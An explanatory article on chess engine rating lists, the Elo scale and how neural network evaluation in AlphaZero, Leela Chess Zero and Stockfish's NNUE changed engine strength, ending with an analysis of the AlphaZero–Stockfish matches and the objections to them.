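# Did neural network evaluation break the chess engine rating record?

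## What do chess engine ratings measure, and who keeps them?

A chess engine is a program that chooses chess moves by searching ahead and scoring the positions it reaches. By the mid-2000s engines could beat the best human players, and since then the useful test of an engine's strength has been games against other engines. Volunteer groups have run millions of these games and publish the results as rating lists, which give each engine a number on the Elo scale.

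For most of this history, people wrote the part of the engine that scores positions. In December 2017, the AI laboratory DeepMind presented AlphaZero, which used a trained neural network instead. Volunteers then built Leela Chess Zero (Leela for short), an open-source engine based on the same approach. In August 2020, Stockfish, the leading free engine, adopted a small neural network of a type called NNUE. The rating lists are the main public record of how much strength such changes added.

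### Search and evaluation

A chess engine generates the legal moves from the current position, then the replies to each move, then the replies to those. There are often thirty or more legal moves at each turn, so the tree of continuations soon becomes too large to search completely, and the engine has to stop somewhere. It uses its evaluation to score each position where it stops, without searching further. The engine then passes these scores back up the tree, assuming that each side will pick its best move, and plays the move with the best guaranteed result.

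Stockfish does this with alpha-beta search, which skips lines that cannot change the choice of move. Suppose the engine has found that one move leads to an equal game, then finds that another lets the opponent win a rook. The second move is already worse than the first, so the engine drops it without searching the opponent's other replies.

Before 2018 the evaluation in nearly every strong engine was handcrafted (people also call it classical). Programmers picked features that chess players care about, such as material, the safety of the king, doubled or passed pawns and the number of squares a piece can reach, and gave each feature a weight. The evaluation was roughly a weighted sum:

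score = Σ weight × (White's count of the feature − Black's count)

Suppose White has an extra knight (+3.0 pawns), a rook on an open file (+0.2) and a slightly exposed king (−0.4), while Black has two extra pawns (−2.0). The score is +0.8, a little under a pawn in White's favour. Real engines had many more terms, and often two weights for each, one for the middlegame and one for the endgame, which they blended as pieces left the board. Developers tuned the weights mostly by playing test games and seeing which values won more.

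A handcrafted evaluation was crude but fast, and speed matters because an engine that scores each position faster can search more positions in the same time. An engine's strength therefore depends on its search, its evaluation and the computer it runs on. A rating measures their combined effect, so a 50-point gain alone doesn't show which of them improved.

### The Elo scale

Arpad Elo devised the scale for human players around 1960. It turns the rating difference between two players into a prediction of their average score, where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. If one player is rated D points above the other, then

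expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

and, going the other way, a player who scores a fraction s of the available points has performed at a level

D = 400 · log₁₀(s / (1 − s))

above the opponent. Take an engine that scores 66 points out of 100. The ratio s/(1 − s) is 0.66/0.34, or 1.94; its logarithm is 0.288; and 400 times that is about 115 points. The same 66 points could come from 66 wins and 34 losses or from 32 wins and 68 draws, and the formula gives 115 in both cases (draws cause trouble of their own when lists use different rating software).

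| Score | Rating difference |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 51% | 7 |
| 55% | 35 |
| 60% | 70 |
| 66% | 115 |
| 75% | 191 |
| 91% | about 400 |
| 99% | 798 |

Near a 50% score, one percentage point corresponds to about 7 rating points. Between 98% and 99%, it corresponds to more than 120, so a few lucky draws in a lopsided match can change the resulting rating substantially. Testers therefore avoid such matches. The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) ran the oldest of the lists discussed here, from 1984 to 2023. In answers to readers' questions written around 1995, it called matches between opponents more than 400 points apart meaningless.

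SSDF's program calculated an engine's rating by applying Elo's formulas to its total score and the average rating of its opponents. In *SSDF Rating List 2023-12-31* (Sandin, 2023), Stockfish 15 had scored 65% over 400 games against opponents averaging 3466. A 65% score adds 108 points to that average, which gives 3574, and the listed rating is 3573.

Every such figure has a margin of error due to chance. If the opponents are evenly matched and never draw, the score in a single game has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the average score over n games has a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. Multiplying by 1.96 for a 95% range, and by 695 to convert score into rating points, gives a margin of about 680/√n. That is 48 points after 200 games, and Sandin's list shows a margin of +50 and −48 for Stockfish 16 after the same number. Draws narrow the margin somewhat, and halving it takes four times as many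 games.

Forty games are too few to show reliably which of two programs is stronger. SSDF warned that two equal programs may well finish one 40-game series 28–12 and the next 12–28. By the rating formula, each result gives the winner a 147-point lead. In 1989 SSDF rated the chess computer Mephisto Polgar at 2057, give or take 57, after 94 games. By 1995 it had played 1,693 games and its rating was 1973, below the original range. SSDF advised against attaching significance to differences of 10 or 20 points.

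### No fixed zero

Both formulas use only the difference between two ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every rating on a list would not change any prediction. Elo ratings are therefore relative to a pool of opponents, and whoever runs the pool has to choose the overall level of the ratings.

Games among computers give only what SSDF called "a relative rating", so its members played several hundred serious tournament games between computers and humans and used the results to tie the list to human ratings. According to the Chessprogramming Wiki, a reference site for engine programmers, SSDF corrected the level by lowering its whole list by 49 points in 1985, then by 23 more, and by another 17 to 22 in 1986, though no engine had become weaker. Even an accurate level would have matched only Swedish ratings, because SSDF reckoned that American ratings ran about 150 points higher for the same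 strength. As engines became much stronger than humans, meaningful games between them became hard to arrange.

Current lists show the same freedom. CCRL (Computer Chess Rating Lists) keeps separate tables for ordinary chess and for variants that shuffle the pieces at the start. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) rated Stockfish 18 at 4093 in one variant, Fischer Random chess, and 3829 in another, Chess324. *CEGT* (Schüle, 2026), from a group called Chess Engines Grand Tournament, rated the same program at 3612 in ordinary chess, which is 481 points below its Fischer Random rating.

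Rating differences within a table are much more consistent from one table to another than the ratings themselves. Stockfish 18 stood 95 points above Dragon 3.3 on both the Fischer Random and Chess324 tables, although the two tables' levels are 264 points apart. Such exact agreement is partly luck, since Clover 9.1's gap to Stockfish was 63 points on one table and 82 on the other. Still, any measurement of what neural networks added has to subtract one rating from another on the same list, because comparing a 3600 from one list with a 3500 from another shows nothing.

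### The three long-running lists

SSDF grew out of a group of subscribers to the computer chess magazine PLY in 1979. It was formally founded in 1984 and printed its first public list that year, according to the blog post *SSDF* (2012). Members tested programs at home on their own computers, at the serious human tournament pace of 40 moves in two hours, then 20 moves in each further hour. Each program had its own computer and could keep calculating during its opponent's turn, which programmers call pondering. It also used its own opening book, a stored collection of prepared first moves.

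Each SSDF entry is a program on a named machine, so one program can have several ratings. In Sandin's table, Arasan 23.4 is rated 3523 on an eight-core AMD Ryzen 7 1800X at 3.6 GHz and 3444 on an older Intel Q6600. The Ryzen was the newest platform in *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2020-12*, the last edition of the list. By then the association had recorded 164,540 games by 440 combinations of program and machine.

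Games at this pace take so long that one tester with three or four machines can hardly play enough of them to matter, as Heinz van Kempen (2006) pointed out in *About CEGT*. Most testers working alone had switched to very fast games. Van Kempen instead pooled hardware, first in a group for amateur engines and then, with Christian Koch, in CEGT, which also included commercial engines. The Chessprogramming Wiki's *Engine Rating Lists* dates the founding of both CEGT and CCRL to 2005.

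The two newer groups also play faster chess than SSDF did. In their notation, "40/15" means 40 moves in 15 minutes, repeating until the game ends. CCRL's main list uses 40/15 on a reference machine, an Intel i7-4770K at 3.5 GHz, and testers with other computers scale the thinking time to match. Older sources refer to this list as 40/40 because the reference machine was then a slower AMD processor. CEGT's main list uses 40/20 and its blitz list 40/4. Schüle (2025), in *CEGT*, counted 2,032,377 games on the main list and 4,189,730 on the blitz list.

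CCRL's published rules give a good idea of what these groups are trying to hold constant. According to CCRL, testers:

- turn pondering off, along with any learning from earlier games
- disable each engine's own opening book and give both sides the same general one, at most 12 moves deep
- give all the engines in an event the same amount of memory for storing positions, apart from a few listed exceptions
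- play about 30 games between any two engines, or 60 if the pairing is interesting, so that no single opponent distorts a rating
- avoid pairings more than about 400 points apart

An engine that can use several processor cores keeps that advantage, and CCRL tests it separately on one core and on four.

| | SSDF | CCRL | CEGT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 1984–2023 | from 2005–06 | from 2005 |
| Main time control | 40 moves in 2 hours, then 20 an hour | 40/15 | 40/20 |
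| Hardware | named standard machines | testers' machines, times scaled to an i7-4770K | testers' machines |
| Opening book | the program's own | general, shared | general, shared |
| Pondering | on | off | off |

Walker objected to the restrictions in *Question to all testers*, asking why anyone would test programs under limits that no owner would accept with prize money at stake. Graham Banks of CCRL replied that the group wanted to measure the engine's strength without the influence of its book or its learning, and that pondering made little difference to relative ratings. He noted that SSDF had chosen otherwise. Both choices seem defensible, but the resulting ratings measure somewhat different things. An SSDF rating describes a complete package as an owner might run it, opening book included. The CCRL and CEGT conditions are better suited to a question about evaluation, since they remove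 at least one other reason for an engine to gain points.

The test conditions have changed, though, even where the lists have kept their names. CCRL's 40/15 list now also includes games played at 15 minutes a side plus 10 seconds a move, and by February 2026 Schüle was describing CEGT's 40/20 list as 10 minutes plus 5 seconds.

### Self-play tests and tournaments

Two other kinds of result turn up constantly in discussions of engine strength, and both can come with Elo figures attached.

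Since 2013, Stockfish's developers have tested changes to the program on Fishtest, a network of volunteers' computers that plays the changed version against the unchanged one. These self-play tests use short time controls such as 60+0.6, meaning 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds a move. By June 2017 the network had played more than 485 million games. Tests need many games because most improvements are tiny. By the rule above, measuring a result to within 5 points takes some 18,500 games, or fewer when many are drawn. Self-play works very well for deciding whether to keep a change, but the pool contains only two players, and they are nearly the same program. If a version beats its predecessor by 100 points, its lead over unrelated engines may be larger or smaller. SSDF had a related worry in the 1990s because programmers tuned their opening books against current rivals, so it also paired new programs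 with old ones that the programmer was unlikely to own.

Tournaments have the opposite weakness, since they offer variety but few games. In the nineteenth season of the Top Chess Engine Championship, in 2020, one league had ten engines and 90 games, 18 for each engine. The margin of error on 18 games is around 160 points, or less when some games are drawn. Many tournaments also let entrants choose their own hardware, so the results rank combinations of engine and computer. Winning a tournament is therefore poor evidence that an engine is 50 or 100 points stronger than its rivals.

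### The line before the change

A rating list puts chess engines from many years on a single scale. In 1984 the top entry on the SSDF list was the Novag Super Constellation, a chess computer with a 4 MHz processor, rated 1631. At the end of 2019 it was Stockfish 10, which still used a handcrafted evaluation, rated 3529. The top rating therefore rose 1,898 points in 35 years, or about 54 a year.

No one could check a gap of that size directly, because by the formula the older machine would score about one point in 56,000 games. The scale instead links the two through chains of intermediate opponents, each within a few hundred points of the next, and small errors can add up along the way. The climb was also uneven. SSDF's top rating rose 303 points in 2008, when a new version of the engine Rybka and a new four-core test machine arrived together, and then barely moved until 2013.

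The frontier (the rating of the best engine of any kind on a list at a given date) rose fairly steadily over decades, thanks to faster computers, better search and better handcrafted formulas for scoring positions. Then, within three years, the leading engines switched from those formulas to trained networks. Did the frontier jump when that happened, by more than a year or two of ordinary progress would have added?

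## How does neural network evaluation work in AlphaZero, Leela and Stockfish?

A handcrafted evaluation is close to a weighted sum, so a rook on an open file gets about the same bonus in every position unless a programmer writes an exception. A neural network instead passes numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and replaces any negative sum with zero (some designs also cap large sums). Because of these cut-offs, one piece's contribution to the final score can depend on where the others stand, without programmer-written exceptions. Training sets the weights, often millions of them, by repeatedly making small adjustments that reduce the network's errors on example positions.

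All this arithmetic takes time away from the search. AlphaZero and Leela evaluate each position very slowly, but their search needs few positions. In 2020, Stockfish's developers instead adopted a network small enough to run inside their existing search.

### AlphaZero's network

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, described a network f that takes a position s and returns two outputs:

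(p, v) = f(s)

AlphaZero's network takes as input a stack of 119 grids, each the size of a chessboard. Of these, 112 describe the last eight positions, with 14 grids for each position. Twelve of the 14 mark where the pieces stand, one for each type of piece on each side, and two record whether the position has occurred before. The other seven grids in the stack hold the side to move, the move count, castling rights and the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move. The grids don't include piece values or measures of king safety.

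The output p, called the policy, gives a probability for every move. The network has a slot for each of 4,672 possible moves (64 starting squares times 73 ways of moving), and the program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1. The output v, called the value, is the expected result for the side to move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, so a v of 0.2 means an expected score of 60%.

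DeepMind had designed the network for Go. It was convolutional, meaning that each layer combines each square with its near neighbours and uses the same weights across the board. This suits Go, where the rules concern adjacent points. Silver and colleagues acknowledged that chess was a worse fit, since a queen can cross the board in one move, but they kept the design.

### Monte Carlo tree search

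AlphaZero and Leela use p and v to grow a tree of positions, one position at a time. Each addition is called a simulation, and it has three steps:

1. Starting from the current position, the engine follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position that it has not yet evaluated.
2. It runs the network once on that position and stores the move probabilities there.
3. It passes v back up the path, updating the average value and the visit count of every move along the way.

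In the first step, the engine prefers moves with a high average value, a high probability and few visits so far. AlphaZero took its rule from AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's earlier Go program. In its basic form, the engine picks the move with the highest total of

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the move's average value so far, P its probability from the network, n its number of visits, N the visits to all moves in that position, and c a constant that sets how much the engine explores.

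Suppose a position has had 100 visits and c is 1. Move A has a probability of 0.40, an average value of 0.10 and 60 visits, so its total is 0.10 + 0.40 × 10/61, or 0.166. Move B has a probability of 0.10, an average value of 0.05 and 5 visits, so its total is 0.05 + 0.10 × 10/6, or 0.217. The next simulation therefore goes to B. If B's average stays at 0.05, three more visits bring its total below A's, and the engine returns to A. If the new visits raise B's average, B keeps getting visits.

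When time runs out, the engine plays the move with the most visits, as *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes for Leela. A move to which the policy gives a tiny probability may get hardly any visits, so a good policy saves a great deal of searching. The policy can also make the engine miss a strong move that looks odd at first.

Silver and colleagues gave a statistical reason for pairing a network with Monte Carlo tree search. A deep network can represent more than a weighted sum can, but it may make erratic errors. Monte Carlo tree search averages the values in each branch, so the errors tend to cancel, whereas alpha-beta search takes the best score at each turn, which may be the one with the largest error. Suppose 30 positions are exactly equal and the errors on them are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.2 pawns. The average of the 30 scores will typically be off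 by about 0.04 pawns, while the highest will be about 0.4 pawns too high.

The evidence at the time supported this argument. Earlier chess programs had combined learned networks with alpha-beta search, and the best of them, DeepChess, reached a strong grandmaster level, well below the top engines. But those networks were also slow, which may have been the bigger handicap. Stockfish has used a network inside alpha-beta search since 2020, and the change made it stronger.

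### How AlphaZero learned

Apart from the rules of chess, AlphaZero started with almost no chess knowledge, and its first games were close to random. Its training repeated a short loop:

1. The program played games against itself with its latest weights, running 800 simulations for each move. It chose moves in proportion to their visits and added some noise to the probabilities, so that the games varied.
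2. For each position it stored the share of visits that each move had received, written π, and later the result of the game, z, which is −1, 0 or +1.
3. It took a batch of 4,096 stored positions and adjusted the weights to bring p closer to π and v closer to z.

The quantity that the third step reduces is the loss:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the result. If the network returned v = 0.2 and the side to move went on to win, the term is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. The middle term penalises a policy that differs from the search's distribution of visits. If the search gave three moves 70%, 20% and 10% of the visits and the network had given them 50%, 30% and 20%, the term is 0.89. Its minimum, if the two matched, would be 0.80. The last term is the sum of the squares of all the weights (θ), multiplied by a small constant, and it discourages large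 weights.

The training loop works because a search with 800 simulations usually chooses better moves than the raw policy does. The network learns to predict the search's choices, which makes the next search stronger. Training the chess version took 700,000 batches, 44 million games and about nine hours on thousands of Google's specialised chips.

Leela's volunteers used the same method but had to spread game generation across many people's computers, because generating the training games takes far more computation than adjusting the network's weights.

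### Why these networks need a graphics card

AlphaZero searched 60,000 chess positions a second and Stockfish searched 60 million, according to *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *Science*, December 2018). The preprint a year earlier gave 80,000 and 70 million. AlphaZero won their match despite searching far fewer positions, so each of its evaluations must have been far more useful than one of Stockfish's.

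The speed is low mainly because the network is large. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that one evaluation by a convolutional network Leela had used in tournaments takes 12.5 billion arithmetic operations. One core of an ordinary processor can do at most roughly 100 billion such operations a second, enough for eight evaluations. On the powerful graphics cards in the paper's tests, the same network ran at about 20,000 simulations a second, or some 250 trillion operations.

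Graphics cards reach such speeds because they have thousands of small arithmetic units working at once. Most multiplications within a layer don't depend on one another, so the card can do them in parallel. It can also process several positions in a batch. Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) is a chip built for the same kind of work. AlphaZero played on a machine with 44 processor cores and four first-generation TPUs, each roughly as fast as a Titan V graphics card. Stockfish also had 44 cores but could not have used a TPU, so it is hard to say what equal hardware would mean.

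DeepMind never released AlphaZero. Leela was freely available, but *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) noted that it needed the latest and best graphics card to run at an acceptable speed.

### A network from Japanese chess

The network that Stockfish adopted came from shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. Yu Nasu proposed it in April 2018 in *EUNN*, a document accompanying an entry in the World Computer Shogi Championship. Nasu called the design NNUE, for "efficiently updatable neural network", and explained how it worked but reported no experiments.

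Most strong shogi programs at the time evaluated a position by adding up learned weights, one for each arrangement of three pieces on the board. A move changes only some of these arrangements, so the program could update the sum quickly by subtracting the old weights and adding the new ones. But a weighted sum cannot directly express that an arrangement helps in one situation and is useless in another. Nasu wanted a network that could express this and still evaluate as many positions per second as the weighted sum, on an ordinary processor and without processing positions in batches.

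Alpha-beta search benefits from evaluating positions one at a time, because the score of one position often determines whether the engine needs to look at the next. If the engine collected a few hundred positions to evaluate together on a graphics card, it would waste time on many that it could have skipped.

People who knew both games brought NNUE from shogi to chess. Shogi programmers had already combined it with a search based on Stockfish's. According to the reference page *Stockfish NNUE*, Hisayori Noda (Nodchip) put an NNUE network into Stockfish 10 in 2019 as a proof of concept. Chess programmers took little notice until mid-2020, when volunteers began to train better networks. Stockfish's developers added NNUE to the official program on 6 August and released it in Stockfish 12 on 2 September.

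### The inputs and layers of NNUE

Each input is the answer to a yes-or-no question about one king and one other piece, such as "Is my king on e1, and is there a knight of mine on f3?" There are 64 squares for the king, 64 for the other piece and 10 kinds of other piece (five types on each side). One further slot for each king square is an unused leftover from shogi, so the total is

64 × (64 × 10 + 1) = 41,024 inputs

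The network uses this set twice, once from the point of view of each king. Nasu named the encoding HalfKP. The fuller "king-piece" (KP) encoding pairs the other pieces with both kings, while HalfKP pairs them only with the player's own king. Almost all the inputs are 0. At the start of a game, the board has 30 pieces other than kings, so exactly 30 of the 41,024 inputs in each set are 1.

The calculation then goes through four layers of weights:

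- The first turns each king's 41,024 inputs into 256 numbers, using the same 10.5 million weights for both kings.
- The second takes all 512 numbers, those of the side to move first, and reduces them to 32.
- The third turns these 32 numbers into another 32.
- The last combines them into a single score.

The first layer holds about 99.8% of the weights, although it takes the least computation to keep up to date. The network doesn't output move probabilities, because alpha-beta search has its own ways of deciding which moves to try first.

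All the numbers are integers. The first layer uses 16-bit integers, and the program limits its results to between 0 and 127 so that they fit into 8 bits. The later layers multiply by 8-bit weights, and the program divides the sums by 64 and limits them to the same range. Small integers lose some precision but save a lot of time. A processor with 256-bit instructions can add sixteen 16-bit numbers, or multiply thirty-two pairs of 8-bit numbers, in one instruction.

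Stockfish's network gets no information about castling rights or whether a pawn has just moved two squares. *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine*, from cp4space, points out that this is tolerable because the search follows the actual rules and the network only supplies approximate scores at the end of each line it searches.

### A worked example of the update

Because every input is 0 or 1, the first layer involves no real multiplication. Each input has its own column of 256 weights, and the program adds up the columns of the inputs that are 1. After a move it can start from the previous total:

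new total = old total − columns of inputs that turned off + columns of inputs that turned on

When White moves a knight from g1 to f3 at the start of a game, the input "king e1, own knight g1" turns off and "king e1, own knight f3" turns on. The program therefore subtracts one column of 256 numbers and adds another. It does the same with the matching inputs for Black's king, which brings the total to four columns, or 1,024 additions and subtractions. Adding up all the active columns afresh would take 30 columns for each king, or 15,360 additions, 15 times as many.

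King moves take more computation. Each of White's inputs includes the square of White's king, so when that king moves, all 30 active inputs turn off and 30 others turn on. The program then has to rebuild White's half of the layer. Black's inputs do not include White's king, so Black's half changes only if the king captures something or castles, which also moves a rook. The table shows the computation needed with 30 pieces besides the kings on the board.

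| What the program computes | Columns | Additions or subtractions |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet move by a piece other than the king | 4 | 1,024 |
| Capture by a piece other than the king | 6 | 1,536 |
| Quiet king move other than castling | 30 | 7,680 |
| Both halves afresh, active inputs only | 60 | 15,360 |
| Both halves afresh, zeros included | 82,048 | 21,004,288 |

A king move at this stage therefore takes 7.5 times as many additions as a quiet knight move. Kings move more in endgames, but by then there are fewer columns to add. With eight other pieces left, rebuilding one half takes 2,048 additions, only twice as many as an ordinary move.

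The later layers have no such shortcut because most of their inputs can change with every move. They require 512 × 32 + 32 × 32 + 32 = 17,440 multiplications for each evaluation, which is most of the remaining computation. Evaluating a quiet move takes about 36,000 operations in all, counting multiplications and additions separately. Leela's convolutional network takes about 350,000 times as many. A graphics card would not speed up such a small network because sending data to the card would take longer than the calculation.

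### Learning from earlier searches

The first Stockfish networks learned from the engine's own searches, whereas AlphaZero had learned from scratch. According to Stockfish's August 2020 announcement, they trained on the evaluations of millions of positions "at moderate search depth". The trainers ran an ordinary Stockfish search on each position and recorded the score it returned, and the network learned to predict that score from the position alone. *Chess AI* (2021) therefore called the network "a search depth multiplier". If it can predict the score from a search several moves deep, using it at the end of another search has an effect similar to looking further ahead.

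Trainers could then repeat the process, using Stockfish with its new network to score a fresh set of positions and training the next network on the results. This resembles AlphaZero's loop, except that the target is mainly a search score rather than a record of how often the search visited each move. It also took far fewer resources to start, and one person or a small group could train a good network within a few days.

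Stockfish's first networks learned from the results of searches that used the handcrafted evaluation to score their final positions. Part of what Stockfish gained in 2020 may therefore be knowledge that people had written into the old formula, which the network extended by learning the scores that deeper searches produced with it.

### What the network cost in speed

Nasu sized the shogi network so that it would not slow the engine down. Chess engines' existing evaluation took less computation than that of shogi engines, and Stockfish did slow down when it adopted a network. In August 2020, Copeland reported in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* that the new version examined more than 50 million positions a second, half the earlier speed. The cp4space article also reports a drop from about 100 million to 50 million.

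Larry Kaufman, a developer of the rival engine Komodo, found a smaller loss of speed. In the forum thread *Stockfish 12 has arrived!* (daniel71, 2020), he described a 500-game match on a single processor thread in which Stockfish 12 ran at about 76% of the speed of Stockfish 11, a loss of about a quarter rather than a half. The loss depends partly on the processor, since newer chips have wider instructions for the network's arithmetic. The developers had also changed Stockfish since the first reports. In August they made it a hybrid, which used the network when material was fairly balanced and the faster handcrafted evaluation when one side was far ahead. That change alone could increase the speed by up to 10%.

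Kaufman also noticed that the slower version searched an average of 0.23 ply deeper (a ply is one move by one side). Other forum members suggested two explanations. Vincent Lejeune thought the network picked better moves in the early, shallow stages of the search. Alpha-beta search can skip more lines when it tries the best moves first, so the tree becomes narrower and deeper. Henk Drost added that the developers had made the search skip more moves since August, because they could now trust shallow scores more.

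Both explanations seem plausible, but an engine's reported depth is a poor measure of how much it has examined. If developers make the search skip more moves, the reported depth goes up whether or not the engine plays better. The speed figures are easier to interpret. Stockfish examined between a quarter and a half fewer positions per second, but scored them more accurately, for a net gain of over 80 points in the developers' first tests.

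Silver and colleagues wrote in 2017 that neural networks in alpha-beta programs had been unable to compete with faster, handcrafted evaluations. Less than three years later a network could, after Nasu had made it small enough and quick enough to update. Chess programs can evidently benefit from a learned evaluation without using AlphaZero's kind of search.

| | AlphaZero, 2018 | Stockfish 12, 2020 |
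|---|---|---|
| Network output | move probabilities and expected result | one score |
| Search | Monte Carlo tree search | alpha-beta |
| Learned from | results and searches of its own games | scores from earlier searches |
| Hardware for play | 4 TPUs and 44 processor cores | ordinary processor |
| Reported speed | 60,000 positions a second | about 50 million or more |

### Later Stockfish networks

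According to the release notes for Stockfish 14 (2021), Leela's team supplied billions of positions with Leela's evaluations, which Stockfish's trainers combined with billions of their own. This let Stockfish learn from a far slower and more elaborate network without running it during games. Stockfish's own network also grew. The Chessprogramming Wiki lists 45,056 inputs for each king in version 14 and an increase from 256 to 520 first-layer results. The new network handled large differences in material better, and parts of it specialised in different phases of the game. A new program for training networks on graphics cards cut training time to a couple of hours, though playing against the engine still required only an ordinary processor.

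Stockfish kept its handcrafted evaluation as a fallback for several more years. Stockfish 16.1 removed it in 2024, leaving all evaluation to neural networks. The same version added a second, smaller network for easily decided positions, where speed matters more than accuracy.

The next large change came in November 2025, when Stockfish's developers added "threat inputs", each of which represents one piece attacking a square that another piece occupies. NCM's *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949* (2025), a log of tests on Stockfish's development versions, records the change, which took more than half a year of joint work. Other engines had tried the idea first. A bishop move can create and end attacks, so it changes more inputs than it did in 2020, and updating them takes more computation. Stockfish 18 was the first release to include these inputs, and its developers could train on over 100 billion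 positions evaluated by Leela.

Version 19 followed in September 2026. According to the Stockfish announcement, the new network drops redundant threat inputs, adds inputs for pairs of pawns, and makes the small second network unnecessary. Its training accounts for the rounding caused by using integers during play. The trainers also used a strong Leela network to rescore all of their hundreds of billions of positions. People are again choosing chess features for the engine, such as threats and pairs of pawns, although training still determines the value of each.

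The developers still give up speed when the gain in accuracy is worth it. NCM's *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620* (2026), an August entry in the test log, describes a network that was slightly slower than its predecessor but evaluated positions better and scored higher in games at very long time controls.

### Leela's transformers

Leela's developers eventually dropped the convolutional design that AlphaZero had inherited from Go. If each layer combines only adjacent squares, information about a bishop on a1 takes seven layers to reach h8. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) argued for the transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. A single transformer layer can combine information from all the squares on the board. The weight of each square depends on the position, so the information passed to a rook's square can come mainly from the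 squares along its row and column.

Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) rated the project's transformer, BT4, 270 points above its best convolutional network when both played without search, choosing the move with the highest probability. BT4 was stronger even though it had fewer weights and needed less computation.

With search, the gain is smaller but still substantial. Monroe and colleagues tested a transformer with 191 million weights against a convolutional network with 195 million, both inside the Leela engine and with the same thinking time. In 2,000 games at each of three time controls, the transformer was ahead by 105 to 112 points. Its evaluations are more accurate and also take less computation, at 7.6 billion operations each instead of 12.5 billion. These were self-play results, but Leela also won three Top Chess Engine Championship events with transformer networks,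 beating Stockfish in the final of one.

Leela's developers have also changed how they train networks. The 191-million-weight network learned from a fixed collection of games that an earlier Leela transformer had played against itself, searching 600 positions for each move, and it became stronger than that earlier network. Because the new network didn't have to generate its own games, its training skipped the part of AlphaZero's loop that takes the most computation. Playing at full strength still takes a lot of computation, and the test matches ran on RTX 4090 and A100 graphics cards.

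## How large was AlphaZero's lead over Stockfish?

DeepMind published two matches between AlphaZero and Stockfish, and AlphaZero won both. The first, announced in December 2017, ended 64–36, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points. The second, a longer match played in early 2018 and published that December, ended 574½–425½, a lead of about 52 points. Both were against Stockfish 8, which used a handcrafted evaluation and was about a year old when the first result came out.

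### The two scores in Elo points

In the 2017 match, Silver and colleagues gave each program one minute for every move. AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none:

score = (28 + 72/2) / 100 = 0.64

lead = 400 · log₁₀(0.64 / 0.36) = 400 × 0.250 = 100 points

In the 2018 match, Silver and colleagues gave each side three hours for the game plus 15 seconds for each move. AlphaZero won 155 games, drew 839 and lost 6:

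score = (155 + 839/2) / 1,000 = 0.5745

lead = 400 · log₁₀(0.5745 / 0.4255) = 400 × 0.130 = 52 points

With this many draws, the margin of error is about 33 points either way for the 2017 match and 8 for the 2018 match. The two ranges, roughly 67 to 133 and 44 to 60, don't overlap, so chance probably doesn't explain the difference. These margins assume the games were independent, which is optimistic because they all began from the same position.

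Some published estimates are larger. ChessBase (2017), a chess news site, reported a 65% score and a lead of about 130 rating points for the first match, and it later reported a lead of 104 points for the second. Neither lead fits the published match scores.

| | 2017 match | 2018 match |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| Thinking time | 1 minute a move | 3 hours a side plus 15 seconds a move |
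| Stockfish's processor | 64 threads | 44 threads on 44 cores |
| Stockfish's hash memory | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| Stockfish's endgame tables | none | up to six pieces |
| AlphaZero's special chips | 4 TPUs | 4 TPUs |
| AlphaZero's lead | 100 points | 52 points |

### Why the longer match gave a smaller lead

When most games end in draws, even a dominant player cannot score much above 50%. In the 2018 match, 83.9% of the games were draws. If AlphaZero had won all 161 of the others, instead of 155, it would have scored 58.05%, a lead of only 56 Elo points. In 2017, 72% of the games were draws and AlphaZero won all the rest, which gave it a lead of 100 points, the maximum at that draw rate. Nearly all of the fall from 100 points to 52 therefore comes from the extra draws rather than the six losses. Silver and colleagues mention in a note that frequent draws compress the Elo scale in chess compared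 with shogi or Go.

More thinking time probably explains some of those extra draws. Over an 80-move game, the 2018 time control allowed an average of two and a half minutes a move, and engines with more time make fewer losing mistakes. Stockfish also had better conditions, and DeepMind used an updated AlphaZero. Because all three changed at once, the two results alone aren't enough to separate their effects.

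AlphaZero's lead also depended heavily on colour. In 2017 it won 25 games and drew 25 with White, a 75% score worth 191 Elo points. With Black it won 3 and drew 47, worth only 21 points.

### The objections to the 2017 match

In *AlphaZero Chess*, Doggers published a long comment by Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers. Romstad objected to the fixed time per move, the year-old version of Stockfish, its small hash memory and a thread count far higher than anyone had properly tested. He expected many more draws under normal conditions, and the 2018 match confirmed this.

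In *AlphaZero Chess is not that strong*, a thread on the TalkChess forum, Lejeune also objected that Stockfish had no opening book. He estimated that a book, better memory, a normal clock and the current version would together make Stockfish 100 rating points stronger, enough to erase AlphaZero's lead.

#### Hash memory

Stockfish keeps the positions it has searched in a hash table, which lets it reuse results when a different order of moves reaches the same position and lets its threads share their findings. Gary Linscott, a Stockfish developer, pointed out in Lejeune's thread that at 70 million positions a second and 10 bytes each, Stockfish would write 700 MB a second. At that rate it would fill its 1 GB table in about a second and a half and overwrite it some 40 times during a one-minute search. He thought 32 or 64 GB would have been right.

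How many rating points Stockfish lost because of this is less clear. H. G. Muller, another chess programmer, replied that an engine loses little strength until it has overfilled its hash table tenfold, which took 14 seconds here. The overfilling then doubled twice more in the rest of the minute, with a loss of 5 to 8 points each time, so he estimated the total loss at 10 to 16 points.

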